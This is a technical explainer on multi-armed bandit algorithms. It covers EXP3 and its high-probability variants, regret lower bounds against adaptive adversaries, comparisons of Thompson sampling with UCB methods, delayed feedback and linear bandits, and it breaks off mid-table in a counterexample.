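With two arms, the product of the two regret guarantees must be at least of order T, the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, a learner with 10,000 rounds can have a worst-case regret of 100 whichever arm is best, or 10 when one arm is best and 1,000 when the other is. If regret is bounded by a constant when one arm is best, it must grow linearly with T in the worst case when the other is best.

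The reason is again a lack of evidence. Suppose the learner guarantees regret of at most $B_A$ whenever A is best. If B is worse by a gap ε, the learner can play B at most $B_A/\varepsilon$ times. Detecting that B is instead better by ε takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ plays, so the learner will miss gaps smaller than about $1/B_A$. Missing a gap of that size for all $T$ rounds adds about $T/B_A$ to the regret.

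Liu and Li's rates match this limit. If Thompson sampling gives one model prior probability p close to 1, its regret is of order $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ when that model is true and $\sqrt{T/(1-p)}$ when the other is. The product of the two is T. In their two-model problem, the extra regret from a confident wrong prior is therefore unavoidable if a confident right prior is to reduce regret this much.

With full feedback, favouring some arms adds much less to the regret against the others. The learner can give an arm a prior weight of ρ and keep regret against it to order $\sqrt{T\ln(1/\rho)}$. For a weight of 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 215, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T/p}$ at p = 0.01.

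For stochastic bandits, Lattimore also gave a version of MOSS that achieves any trade-off on the frontier to within a constant factor. It gives favoured arms wider confidence bounds and subtracts a fixed amount from each arm's index, with a smaller deduction for favoured arms. In a simulation with two arms and 5,000 rounds, the regret targets were about 17 for the favoured arm and 292 for the other. The modified algorithm did much better than ordinary MOSS when the favoured arm was best and much worse when it was not.

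## How does EXP3 cope with rewards that follow no distribution?

UCB and Thompson sampling treat an arm's past rewards as evidence about a fixed mean. An adversarial environment has no fixed means, so past rewards may be a poor guide to future ones. EXP3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", assumes only that rewards are bounded. It picks an arm at random using calculated probabilities, then uses the chosen arm's probability to correct for the rewards it did not observe.

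### Why the learner has to randomise

An adversary who knows a deterministic learner's rule can predict every choice. In each round it gives a reward of 0 to the arm that the learner is about to play and 1 to all the others. The learner earns nothing. The K arms together offer (K − 1)T over the game, so the best of them offers at least the average, and regret is at least

$$T\left(1-\frac1K\right).$$

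With two arms and 10,000 rounds, this regret is 5,000. UCB1's regret can be this large because the algorithm is deterministic. The adversary can simulate the learner and fix the whole sequence of rewards before the first round, so it does not need to observe the learner's actual choices.

A learner that tosses a fair coin between two arms avoids this trap. The adversary may know the probabilities but not how the coin will land, so whichever arm it sets to 0, the learner earns 0.5 per round on average. If the adversary spreads the zeros evenly, each arm offers 5,000 and the learner has no regret on average. To cause regret, the adversary has to make one arm better over the whole game, and a learner can detect that. A fair coin would still pick both arms equally often, so EXP3 adjusts the probabilities as it observes rewards.

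### Estimating the losses of unplayed arms

EXP3 is easiest to describe in terms of losses, $\ell_{i,t} = 1 - X_{i,t}$. The average loss observed on an arm is no longer a safe summary of its performance, because it covers only the rounds in which the learner played that arm, and an adversary can make the other rounds quite different. EXP3 instead estimates every arm's loss in every round. If $p_{i,t}$ is the probability of playing arm i in round t, the estimate is

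$$\hat\ell_{i,t} = \begin{cases}\ell_{i,t}/p_{i,t} & \text{if the learner plays arm } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is importance weighting. An arm played one time in five has each observed loss counted five times, to stand in for the four rounds in which the learner typically saw nothing. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over the learner's draw:

$$p_{i,t}\cdot\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{p_{i,t}} + (1-p_{i,t})\cdot 0 = \ell_{i,t}.$$

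EXP3's loss estimates can be far off in any single round. In an example from Koolen, four arms have losses of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the learner plays them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the learner draws the third arm, its estimates are 0, 0, 2.67 and 0.

The variance of the estimate is $\ell^2(1-p)/p$, which grows without limit as the playing probability $p$ falls, so EXP3's estimates are least reliable for the arms it rarely plays. For a loss of 1, the variance is 4 when $p = 0.2$ and 99 when $p = 0.01$.

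### Turning estimates into probabilities

Let $\hat L_{i,t}$ be the sum of arm i's estimated losses up to round t. All arms start with the same probability, and after each round EXP3 sets

$$p_{i,t+1} = \frac{e^{-\eta \hat L_{i,t}}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta \hat L_{j,t}}}.$$

The learning rate η controls how quickly the learner concentrates on the arm with the lowest estimated loss. A smaller η keeps its play close to uniform for longer. The standard choice is $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, which is about 0.0083 for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

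Suppose B has probability 0.2, and the learner plays it and loses 1. B's estimated loss is 1/0.2 = 5, so its weight is multiplied by $e^{-0.0083\times5}$, or about 0.959. After rescaling, B's probability is about 0.193. If the learner had played A and lost 1, A's estimated loss would have been only 1/0.8 = 1.25, and B's probability would have risen to about 0.202. B's fall is about four times as large as its rise but a quarter as likely, so if both arms lose 1 in a round, the two possible changes cancel almost exactly on average, as they should when neither arm is better.

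### Where the exploration comes from

EXP3 returns to neglected arms without using a confidence bonus or a posterior. In each round, the estimated loss of an unplayed arm is 0, while the arm that the learner keeps playing accumulates losses. Suppose B's estimated total loss in the running example is 500 higher than A's, so that the learner plays B only 1.5 per cent of the time. A loses 0.4 per round on average, so the odds of playing B double about every 210 rounds while the learner plays only A. If the learner then plays B and loses, B's estimated total rises by about 65 and the odds of playing it fall by roughly 40 per cent.

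If the favoured arm never incurs a loss, the learner does not shift towards the others. This adds no regret, because no other arm can do better in those rounds.

This mechanism depends on using losses rather than rewards. With estimated rewards, an unplayed arm would get 0 while other arms gained, so it would fall further behind. The original EXP3 of Auer and colleagues used rewards and mixed in some uniformly random play. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi credit Gilles Stoltz with noticing in 2005 that this mixing is unnecessary.

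### Proof of the regret bound

For losses fixed in advance, the expected regret of EXP3 is at most

$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta KT}{2}.$$

The proof tracks the total weight $W_t = \sum_i e^{-\eta\hat L_{i,t}}$, which starts at $W_0 = K$.

1. In each round, the total weight changes by the factor $W_t/W_{t-1} = \sum_i p_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\hat\ell_{i,t}}$. Since $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ for $x \ge 0$ and $\ln(1+x)\le x$, the logarithm of this factor is at most
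$$-\eta\sum_i p_{i,t}\hat\ell_{i,t}+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i p_{i,t}\hat\ell_{i,t}^2.$$
2. The final total is at least the weight of any single arm k, so $\ln(W_T/K) \ge -\eta\hat L_{k,T}-\ln K$.
3. Add up the first inequality over all rounds, combine it with the second and divide by η:
$$\sum_{t}\sum_i p_{i,t}\hat\ell_{i,t}-\hat L_{k,T}\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t}\sum_i p_{i,t}\hat\ell_{i,t}^2.$$
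4. Only the played arm has a non-zero estimate, and multiplying that estimate by the arm's probability gives back the observed loss. The double sum on the left is therefore exactly the learner's total loss. Because the estimates are unbiased, $\hat L_{k,T}$ averages to arm k's true total loss. The left-hand side thus averages to the regret against arm k.
5. On the right, arm i contributes $p_i\hat\ell_i^2$, which equals $p_i(\ell_i/p_i)^2$ with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. Its average is $\ell_i^2$, which is at most 1, so the K arms contribute at most K per round.

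The huge variance does not ruin the average because two effects cancel in the last step. An arm with a tiny probability of being chosen has estimates that vary widely, but it also has little influence on what the learner does.

A small learning rate makes the first term of the bound large, because the learner is slow to leave poor arms. A large one makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts to noise. The terms are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$, which gives

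$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \sqrt{2KT\ln K}.$$

With two arms and 10,000 rounds, EXP3's bound is about 167, whatever the rewards. If the learner could see every arm's loss, it could use the corresponding method, Hedge, whose bound is $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$, or about 59. EXP3's bound is far below UCB1's bound of 858 for stochastic problems at this horizon, but on a fixed problem the order reverses as the number of rounds grows. At a million rounds, the bounds for the running example are about 1,665 for EXP3 and 1,106 for UCB1.

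### What EXP3 needs

Losses must lie in a known range. If they run from 0 to 10, the learner has to divide them by 10 first, and the regret bound becomes ten times as large in the original units.

The learner's current draw must also stay hidden until the adversary has set the losses. The adversary may know the algorithm, the learning rate, all past choices and the current probabilities, but if it also sees the current draw, it can again cause regret of T(1 − 1/K). A predictable random-number generator would have the same effect.

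The standard learning rate depends on the horizon, but a moderate error in the horizon raises the bound only modestly. If η is c times its best value, the bound is multiplied by (c + 1/c)/2. For example, if η is set for 2,500 rounds but the game lasts 10,000, η is twice its best value and the bound rises by a quarter, to about 208. If the horizon is unknown, the learner can use $\eta_t=\sqrt{\ln K/(Kt)}$, which decreases over time. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a bound of $2\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ for this version, or about 235 here.

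Against an adaptive adversary, the proof still bounds pseudo-regret, because the reward estimates are unbiased for any arm chosen before the game. Bounding expected regret requires a stronger argument, because the arm that turns out best may depend on the learner's own draws, and the estimates for an arm chosen afterwards may be biased.

### Removing the logarithm of K

EXP3's bound exceeds the lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$. The factor comes from the exponential weights. Pogodin and Lattimore (2019), in *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, treat EXP3 as one member of a family called follow the regularised leader. In each round, a member of this family chooses the probabilities that minimise

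$$\sum_i p_i\hat L_{i,t-1}+F(p).$$

The first term favours arms with low estimated losses. The regulariser F penalises concentrated probabilities, which stops the learner from committing too early. EXP3 corresponds to $F(p)=\frac1\eta\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, apart from a constant. INF, the method Audibert and Bubeck used to remove the logarithm, includes the case $F(p)=-\frac2\eta\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}$, called the ½-Tsallis regulariser. Under this regulariser, an arm's probability falls with the inverse square of its excess estimated loss instead of exponentially, so poor arms keep a larger share of the plays.

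The regret bound again has two parts, a cost for starting from uniform play and a cost per round for reacting to noise.

| Regulariser | Starting cost | Cost per round | Bound with the best η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (EXP3) | ln K/η | ηK/2 | √(2KT ln K) |
| ½-Tsallis (INF) | 2√K/η | η√K | 2√(2KT) |

After tuning, the regret bound depends on the product of its two terms, which grows as K ln K for EXP3 and as K for INF. The per-round term is smaller for INF because INF reacts less to losses on rarely played arms. For a small learning rate η, an observed loss of 1 lowers an arm's weight by about η under EXP3, however small the arm's probability p is, but by only about $2\eta\sqrt p$ under INF.

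MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) describes the resulting rate of $\sqrt{KT}$ as optimal for pseudo-regret. In the simple form above, though, INF's bound is lower than EXP3's only when there are 55 or more arms. With a learning rate that declines over time, the same regulariser also achieves logarithmic regret in stochastic environments.

### Low average regret can hide large swings

A bound on expected regret limits the average regret over the learner's random draws, but the regret in a single run can be much higher. In the following two-arm game of 10,000 rounds, the losses are fixed in advance.

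| Rounds | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | 0 | about 0.3 |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 1 | 0 |

B is the better arm overall, with a total loss of about 1,500 against 5,000 for A. Suppose that with 1,300 rounds of the first half left, EXP3 has reduced B's probability to 0.0001. This means B's estimated total loss is about 1,100 higher than A's.

If the learner does not play B again before the change, A's estimated loss catches up with B's after about 1,100 rounds of the second half, and the learner then switches to B. Its total loss is about 1,200, so it beats the best single arm by 300. But there is a 12 per cent chance that it plays B once more in the first half, which adds 0.3/0.0001 = 3,000 to B's estimated loss. It then switches only after about 4,100 rounds of losses on A, and its regret is about 2,700.

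The average regret over these two outcomes is about 60, within the bound of 167. Regret can be negative because a learner that switches arms at the right time earns more than any single arm would, and these negative values offset the large positive ones in the average.

Pogodin and Lattimore proved that this problem also affects algorithms with many other regularisers. Like EXP3, they typically have regret with variance of order T² when they use ordinary importance weighting and a learning rate that does not adapt to the data. The standard deviation is then of order T, the largest order possible when losses are bounded.

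Mixing in uniform play gives every arm a minimum probability, but if uniform play is rare enough to lose little reward, the estimates can still vary widely. If the learner plays uniformly in a fraction $1/\sqrt T$ of rounds and T = 10,000, each of two arms is chosen with probability at least 0.005, and the variance of one estimate can still be about 200. Over the whole game, the standard deviation of an arm's estimated total reward can reach 1,400.

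### EXP3.P: a bonus and forced exploration

EXP3.P, also from Auer and colleagues, changes the estimates as well as the probabilities. In the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse, the learner estimates each arm's reward as

$$\hat X_{i,t}=\frac{X_{i,t}\,\mathbf 1\{A_t=i\}+\beta}{p_{i,t}},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{A_t=i\}$ is 1 if the learner plays arm i and 0 otherwise. The extra $\beta/p_{i,t}$ goes to every arm in every round and is largest for the arms that the learner rarely plays. It makes the estimates deliberately too high. With probability at least 1 − δ, an arm's true total reward exceeds its estimated total by at most $\ln(1/\delta)/\beta$. The estimated totals thus work much like UCB's indices, although they bound the rewards that the adversary actually set, not a mean.

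The learner also plays uniformly at random in a fixed share of rounds. With β chosen to suit δ, regret is at most

$$5.15\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For two arms, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,680. With a slightly different β, a single version has a guarantee for every δ at once, and averaging over δ bounds expected regret even against an adaptive adversary, by about 776 in this case.

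Forced exploration takes up a large share of rounds when there are many arms. With 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, EXP3.P picks an arm uniformly at random in about 23 per cent of rounds, even after it has found the best arm.

### EXP3-IX: exploring through the estimates

Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed that a learner can have a high-probability guarantee without forced exploration, which many researchers had believed essential. His algorithm, EXP3-IX, is EXP3 with one change. When the learner plays arm i, the estimated loss is

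$$\tilde\ell_{i,t}=\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{p_{i,t}+\gamma},$$

where γ is half the learning rate, or about 0.0042 in the two-arm game. For an arm with probability 0.2, an observed loss of 1 counts as 4.9 instead of 5. For B at a probability of 0.0001, the disastrous play would add about 70 to its estimate instead of 3,000.

The loss estimates are now too low on average, especially for rarely played arms. These arms look better than they are, so the learner returns to them more often. "IX" stands for implicit exploration. Kocák, Neu and colleagues had introduced the method in 2014, in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*, for problems where one play also reveals the losses of some other arms. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes it as "merely pretending to explore", since it biases the loss estimates, whereas explicit exploration biases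 the choice of arms.

The guarantee rests on a bound on how far an arm's estimated total can rise above its true total.

1. Compare the new estimate with the ordinary one, $\hat\ell$. For losses between 0 and 1, $e^{2\gamma\tilde\ell}\le 1+2\gamma\hat\ell$.
2. The ordinary estimate averages to the true loss ℓ, so the average of $e^{2\gamma\tilde\ell}$ is at most $1+2\gamma\ell$, which is at most $e^{2\gamma\ell}$.
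3. Multiply over all rounds. If D is the arm's estimated total minus its true total, the average of $e^{2\gamma D}$ is at most 1.
4. By Markov's inequality, D exceeds a with probability at most $e^{-2\gamma a}$. Setting this to δ/K and adding up over the arms shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no arm's estimated total is more than $\ln(K/\delta)/(2\gamma)$ too high.

In the two-arm game with δ = 0.01, this limit is about 640. In the bad run of EXP3 above, B's estimated total was about 2,600 too high. The argument does not depend on the adversary being oblivious, so it also covers an adaptive one.

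When the learner tunes γ and η to δ, the leading term of Neu's regret bound is $2\sqrt{2KT\ln(K/\delta)}$. This is about 920, compared with 1,680 for EXP3.P. If the learner keeps the standard learning rate, the guarantee holds for all δ simultaneously, but the bound grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$ rather than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$.

Neu compared EXP3, EXP3.P and EXP3-IX on ten arms over a million rounds. Eight arms had a mean loss of 0.5 and one had 0.4. The tenth had 0.6 for the first half and 0.1 afterwards. Over 50 runs at each of a wide range of learning rates, EXP3-IX had much lower regret than EXP3.P and coped with the change far more reliably than EXP3. In several of his experiments, the learner played every arm roughly $\sqrt T$ times, although no rule required this. Neu left open whether every good algorithm must do so.

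### The extra price of an adaptive adversary

Both high-probability guarantees contain ln(K/δ), while a 2016 lower bound by Gerchinovitz and Lattimore contained only ln(1/δ). Against oblivious adversaries, a 2010 algorithm by Audibert and Bubeck matches that lower bound, so the ln K is avoidable. For adaptive adversaries the question stayed open until Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni settled it in *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026). They proved that for small δ and long horizons, every algorithm faces some adaptive adversary that causes regret of order

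$$\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$$

with probability at least δ. With 1,000 arms and δ = 0.01, this is about 1.6 times the oblivious rate, ignoring constants.

The adversary secretly picks K/32 favoured arms and gives each a small bonus, which lowers its loss by order ε. It permanently removes an arm's bonus once the learner has played that arm 4T/K times, so the learner can collect bonuses in at most T/8 rounds. If the learner plays a favoured arm fewer than 4T/K times, that arm keeps its bonus in all T rounds, and the learner's regret is measured against it. To avoid large regret, the learner therefore has to play every favoured arm 4T/K times.

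Each arm's bonus stops after 4T/K plays, so the learner can use up only a quarter of the arms in T plays and must find out which ones are favoured. Missing even one favoured arm causes large regret, so the learner needs evidence of roughly K to 1 about each arm. By the reasoning behind the Lai–Robbins bound, this takes about ln K/ε² plays per arm. If ε is a small multiple of $\sqrt{K\ln K/T}$, the bonus stops before the learner can gather this much evidence, and regret is of order εT, or $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$.

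An oblivious adversary cannot withdraw a bonus in response to the learner's plays, so the learner has to find only one favoured arm and can keep playing it.

The construction also forces expected regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ when there are many arms, which confirms a 2010 conjecture by Audibert and Bubeck. INF's bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ therefore cannot extend from pseudo-regret to expected regret against an adaptive adversary.

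## Which has lower average regret on stochastic problems?

When each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, the guarantees of all three methods apply. Thompson sampling and KL-UCB usually have the lowest average regret, with UCB1 higher. EXP3 can match UCB1 on a hard problem, but its regret exceeds UCB1's as the gap between the arms' mean rewards or the number of rounds grows. The main bounds for yes-or-no rewards are below, with their values for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

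| Method | Gap-dependent bound | Value for means 0.6 and 0.5 | Worst-case bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | $\sum_i 8\ln T/\Delta_i$ + constant | 737 | order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ | 858 |
| KL-UCB | $\sum_i \Delta_i\ln T/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)$ + smaller terms | 45 (leading term only) | order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ | 429 × a constant |
| Thompson sampling (Beta) | same leading term as KL-UCB | 45 (leading term only) | order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ | 429 × a constant |
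| EXP3 | none for the standard version | – | $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ | 167 |

The table can't be used to rank the methods at 10,000 rounds, because the figures for UCB1 and EXP3 are upper bounds that hold at that horizon, whereas the 45 leaves out terms that can be large. Thompson sampling with normal draws also has a gap-dependent bound, of order $\ln(T\Delta^2)/\Delta$ for each inferior arm (Hu and colleagues). In the running example, $\ln(T\Delta^2)$ is 4.6, half of $\ln T$.

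### Why EXP3 pays √T on easy problems

EXP3's regret on the running example is easy to approximate if we ignore noise and suppose that its estimated losses equal the true averages. After t rounds, B's estimated total loss is then Δt higher than A's, so EXP3 plays B with probability $1/(1+e^{\eta\Delta t})$. Each play of B costs Δ. Substituting u = ηΔt, the total is about

$$\Delta\int_0^\infty\frac{dt}{1+e^{\eta\Delta t}}=\frac1\eta\int_0^\infty\frac{du}{1+e^{u}}=\frac{\ln 2}{\eta}.$$

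With the standard learning rate of 0.0083, this is 83. (Stopping the integral at 10,000 rounds makes almost no difference, because by then EXP3 plays B only about once in 4,000 rounds.)

The gap cancels out of EXP3's regret. If B is four times as far behind, each play of B adds four times as much regret, but EXP3 moves away from B four times as fast. UCB1 and KL-UCB benefit much more from a large gap, because the number of plays of B they need falls roughly with the square of the gap. The next table uses the same approximation for all three methods. For the UCB methods, this means setting each arm's observed average reward equal to its true mean, and for KL-UCB it also means dropping the ln ln t term.

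| Method | Means 0.6 and 0.5, T = 10,000 | Means 0.9 and 0.5, T = 10,000 | Means 0.6 and 0.5, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3 | 83 | 83 | 833 |
| UCB1 | 88 | 38 | 249 |
| KL-UCB | 30 | 6 | 64 |

EXP3 has higher regret on stochastic problems because of its low learning rate, η. It plays two arms at nearly equal rates until their estimated total losses differ by about 1/η, which is 120 at 10,000 rounds and 1,200 at a million. The rate is set this low because an adversary could later reverse a smaller lead. This is unnecessary on a stochastic problem, where a gap that is clear after a few hundred plays will persist.

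Noise adds to the 83. The first term of EXP3's regret bound, ln K/η, is also 83, and the second term accounts for noise. The second term would be another 83 if every loss were 1, but the average squared losses in the running example are 0.4 and 0.5, which reduces it to about 37. EXP3's regret in this example is therefore at most about 121. Importance weighting alone does not make regret grow as √T, since INF with a declining learning rate also uses it and has logarithmic regret on stochastic problems.

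### How much of Thompson sampling's lead comes from loose confidence bounds?

Kaufmann and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with UCB, KL-UCB and Bayes-UCB on two problems with yes-or-no rewards. One had means of 0.2 and 0.25, and the other had means of 0.8 and 0.9. They averaged the results over 20,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each. At 10,000 rounds, the leading terms of the Lai–Robbins asymptotic lower bound on regret are about 66 for the first problem and 21 for the second. Thompson sampling always had lower regret than KL-UCB, and over long horizons it also had lower regret than Bayes-UCB. Thompson sampling, KL-UCB and Bayes-UCB all did much better than UCB, even in the early rounds.

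They also ran a ten-armed problem for 20,000 rounds, with a mean reward of 0.1 for one arm and between 0.01 and 0.05 for the others. The methods that attain the Lai–Robbins constant had average regret close to the leading term of about 173, and sometimes below it. Of these methods, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret and needed the least computation. It makes one random draw per arm, whereas KL-UCB solves an equation and Bayes-UCB computes a quantile.

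In the long run, Thompson sampling's entire lead over UCB1 comes from UCB1's overly wide confidence bounds, not from sampling itself. In the running example, the sharper analysis of UCB1 gives a leading regret term of 20 ln T. KL-UCB, which uses tighter confidence bounds, has the same leading term as Thompson sampling, 4.9 ln T.

At finite horizons, better confidence bounds also remove most of the excess regret when means are low. *Improved Multiplayer Bandit Algorithm for Bernoulli Rewards* (2026) ran the same algorithm with a Hoeffding bonus and with a KL bound, changing nothing else. On nine arms with means between 0.02 and 0.15, the KL bound cut regret over 100,000 rounds from about 1,900 to 250. These figures are averages of only ten runs, but the 7.6-fold reduction is close to the 9.1-fold one theory predicted.

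*Comparison of Regret in UCB Algorithms and Thompson Sampling* (2025) illustrates why the choice of UCB version matters. It used simulated problems built from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. With Beta-distributed rewards and 5,000 rounds, Thompson sampling had regret of about 16 and UCB more than 70. In the multiplayer experiment, changing only the confidence bound produced a larger ratio between regrets, although the problems are too different for a direct comparison.

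The difference between UCB and Thompson sampling can be hard to see when both are suited to the reward distribution. *Achieving adaptivity and optimality for multi-armed bandits using Exponential-Kullback Leibler Maillard Sampling* (2025) kept the means from Kaufmann and colleagues' two problems but used normal, gamma and Poisson rewards. Over 10,000 rounds, KL-UCB, kl-UCB++ and a version of Thompson sampling performed about equally well. With only 64 runs per problem, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage that would show up in 20,000 runs. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) likewise attributes Bayes-UCB's frequent advantage over classical UCB to tighter intervals.

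So most of the lead over UCB1 disappears, but simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that some remains for yes-or-no rewards. Part of what remains may again come from the bound, because the KL-UCB index in their paper uses an evidence threshold of ln t + ln ln T, which is 24 per cent higher than ln t at round 10,000.

### The advertising and news experiments

In 2011, Chapelle and Li ran experiments at Yahoo that helped revive interest in Thompson sampling. *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* begins with simulations of 10 and 100 arms, where the best arm had a mean of 0.5 and the others were lower by 0.1 or 0.02. Thompson sampling had lower regret than UCB in every case.

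They used a UCB index that they called tight, and reported that other bounds, including UCB1's, did worse. But the index was wide by later standards. In the 100-round record, their index for A would be 0.89, compared with 0.99 for UCB1 and 0.78 for KL-UCB without the ln ln t term.

Their second experiment used real page visits and display advertisements, but a model based on real clicks simulated the clicks, because real records show clicks only for the advertisements that were displayed. There were about 13,000 visits per hour, with an average of 1,364 eligible advertisements per visit. Every method predicted clicks with the same regression model, updated hourly. LinUCB, a UCB method for such models, adds a multiple of the prediction's standard deviation to the prediction. The test lasted four days, with regret measured in click-through rate.

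| Method | Settings | Regret (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | posterior spread × 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 4.45, 3.72, 3.81 |
| LinUCB | bonus × 0.5, 1, 2 | 4.99, 4.22, 4.14 |
| Epsilon-greedy | exploration rate 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | 5.05, 4.98, 5.22 |
| Greedy | – | 5.00 |
| Random choice | – | 31.95 |

Unmodified Thompson sampling had about 8 per cent less regret than the best LinUCB, but LinUCB was still improving at the largest bonus tested, so a larger bonus might have narrowed the difference. The greedy algorithm did surprisingly well, and Chapelle and Li suggest that the changes between visits were enough to cause some exploration.

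The news experiment used real clicks from a week in June 2009, when Yahoo's front page showed randomly chosen articles to a fraction of its visitors. This produced more than 34 million records, with about 20 articles in the pool at a time. An evaluator can test an algorithm on these records by keeping only the visits where the algorithm picks the article the visitor actually saw. These visits are representative because the articles were shown at random. Chapelle and Li repeated the test with delays of 10, 30 and 60 minutes before the algorithms received new data. UCB worked well at 10 minutes but got worse as the delay grew, and at 60 minutes Thompson sampling was significantly better than the alternatives.

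### Delayed and batched feedback

Delayed feedback hurts UCB because its index barely changes until results arrive, so it keeps playing the same arm. Suppose that A then fails five times in a row in the 100-round record, which puts B's UCB1 index just ahead. If the next 1,000 results arrive together at the end, UCB1 plays B 1,000 times, for a regret of 100. Without the delay, it would have updated its indices after one play of B. With the same record, Thompson sampling plays B with a probability of about 15 per cent in each round, which gives about 150 plays of B and a regret of 15.

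Agrawal and Goyal give the same explanation for the experimental results, that a randomised learner is unlikely to get trapped in an early bad decision while it waits. UCB1 could avoid the problem and remain optimistic if it counted plays still awaiting results when it calculated its bonuses. B's bonus would then shrink during the wait, and the learner would return to A.

Chapelle and Li measured the effect in a simulation with ten arms over a million rounds. In each round, a new arm replaced an old one with probability 0.001. These are the average regrets over 100 runs.

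| Rounds between updates | UCB | Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 25,662 | 9,049 | 2.84 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

Most of the difference in regret between UCB and Thompson sampling was already there without delay. Delaying updates to every 100 rounds widened it, raising UCB's regret by 54 per cent and Thompson sampling's by 27 per cent.

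On a problem with fixed arms, delay matters less in the long run. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) lists a bound of order

$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\left(\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i}+\sigma_{\max}\Delta_i\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest number of results outstanding at any time. In the running example with 1,000 results outstanding, the second term is 100, the same as the cost of UCB1's bad batch above. This term does not grow with the horizon. In Chapelle and Li's simulation the cost kept recurring because about 1,000 new arms appeared. The move from immediate updates to batches of 1,000 added roughly 200 to UCB's regret per new arm, and 50 to Thompson sampling's.

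With adversarial losses, the extra regret grows with the horizon. Under a constant delay, it is of order $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the sum of the delays over all rounds.

### Linear bandits

In the problems discussed so far, playing one arm gives no information about the others. In a linear bandit, each arm is a known vector x of d features, and its mean reward is $x^\top\theta$ for an unknown vector θ that all arms share. For example, a news site might describe each article by its subject, length and source. The site can then use clicks on one football article to help estimate the appeal of others, so the learner can choose among thousands of arms without trying each one.

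Both methods start from a least-squares estimate $\hat\theta$. UCB builds an ellipsoid of plausible values around it and scores each arm by the highest mean reward that any value in the ellipsoid gives. Thompson sampling draws one vector from a normal distribution around $\hat\theta$ and plays the arm that would be best if the draw were correct. *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations* (Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári, 2026) points out that Thompson sampling is easier to compute when there are many arms, because each round only requires maximizing a linear function, without UCB's nonlinear bonus.

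UCB has the better frequentist bounds. Ignoring logarithms, they are of order $d\sqrt T$ for linear UCB and $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for Thompson sampling, where $d$ is the number of features. With 100 features, the second is ten times as large. No algorithm can improve on $d\sqrt T$ for every set of arms. Thompson sampling reaches that rate for Bayesian regret, so the extra factor of $\sqrt d$ appears only when the analysis doesn't assume that the true $\theta$ is drawn from the learner's prior.

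The factor comes from making the draws wider. The usual proof needs each draw to have some fixed probability of making the best arm look at least as good as it is. If the estimate errs in exactly the direction that makes the best arm look bad, a random draw rarely corrects the error, because in d dimensions it has only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length in any particular direction. Multiplying the spread by about $\sqrt d$ solves this, but the learner then explores more in every direction.

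*On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) showed that the extra spread is sometimes necessary. Its examples end with a choice between two arms. One always has a mean of 0 and gives no information about θ. The other may be better, but earlier rounds have biased the estimate against it. Thompson sampling without the extra spread keeps choosing the uninformative arm, and its regret can grow linearly for a number of rounds exponential in d. This failure requires the true prior or noise to differ from what the algorithm assumes, but even observations with less noise than expected can cause it. Linear UCB avoids this failure because its ellipsoid covers errors in every direction.

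The factor disappears when the arms form a smooth, strongly curved set, such as a solid ball. For such sets, Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, proved a bound of order $d\sqrt T\log T$ for unmodified Thompson sampling. On these sets, a small change in the drawn vector produces a small change in the chosen arm. Even draws that underestimate the best arm lead to varied plays that reduce the uncertainty, so the learner does not get stuck on an uninformative arm.

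These bounds do not predict the ranking in simulations, where the width of the confidence set again matters. In *A Unified Optimism-Agnostic Framework for Linear Bandits over Spherical Action Sets* (2026), Thompson sampling and a UCB method with a fixed, narrow confidence set had almost identical regret over 100,000 rounds. With a wider set that depended on the horizon, the same UCB method explored more and had higher regret.

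Both approaches also share a weakness that worst-case bounds hide. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, proved that neither can always match the best long-run regret in linear bandits, and that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. Their counterexample needs only three arms and two features. Take θ = (1, 0), noise of variance 1, and these arms:

| Arm | Features | Mean reward |
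|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 |
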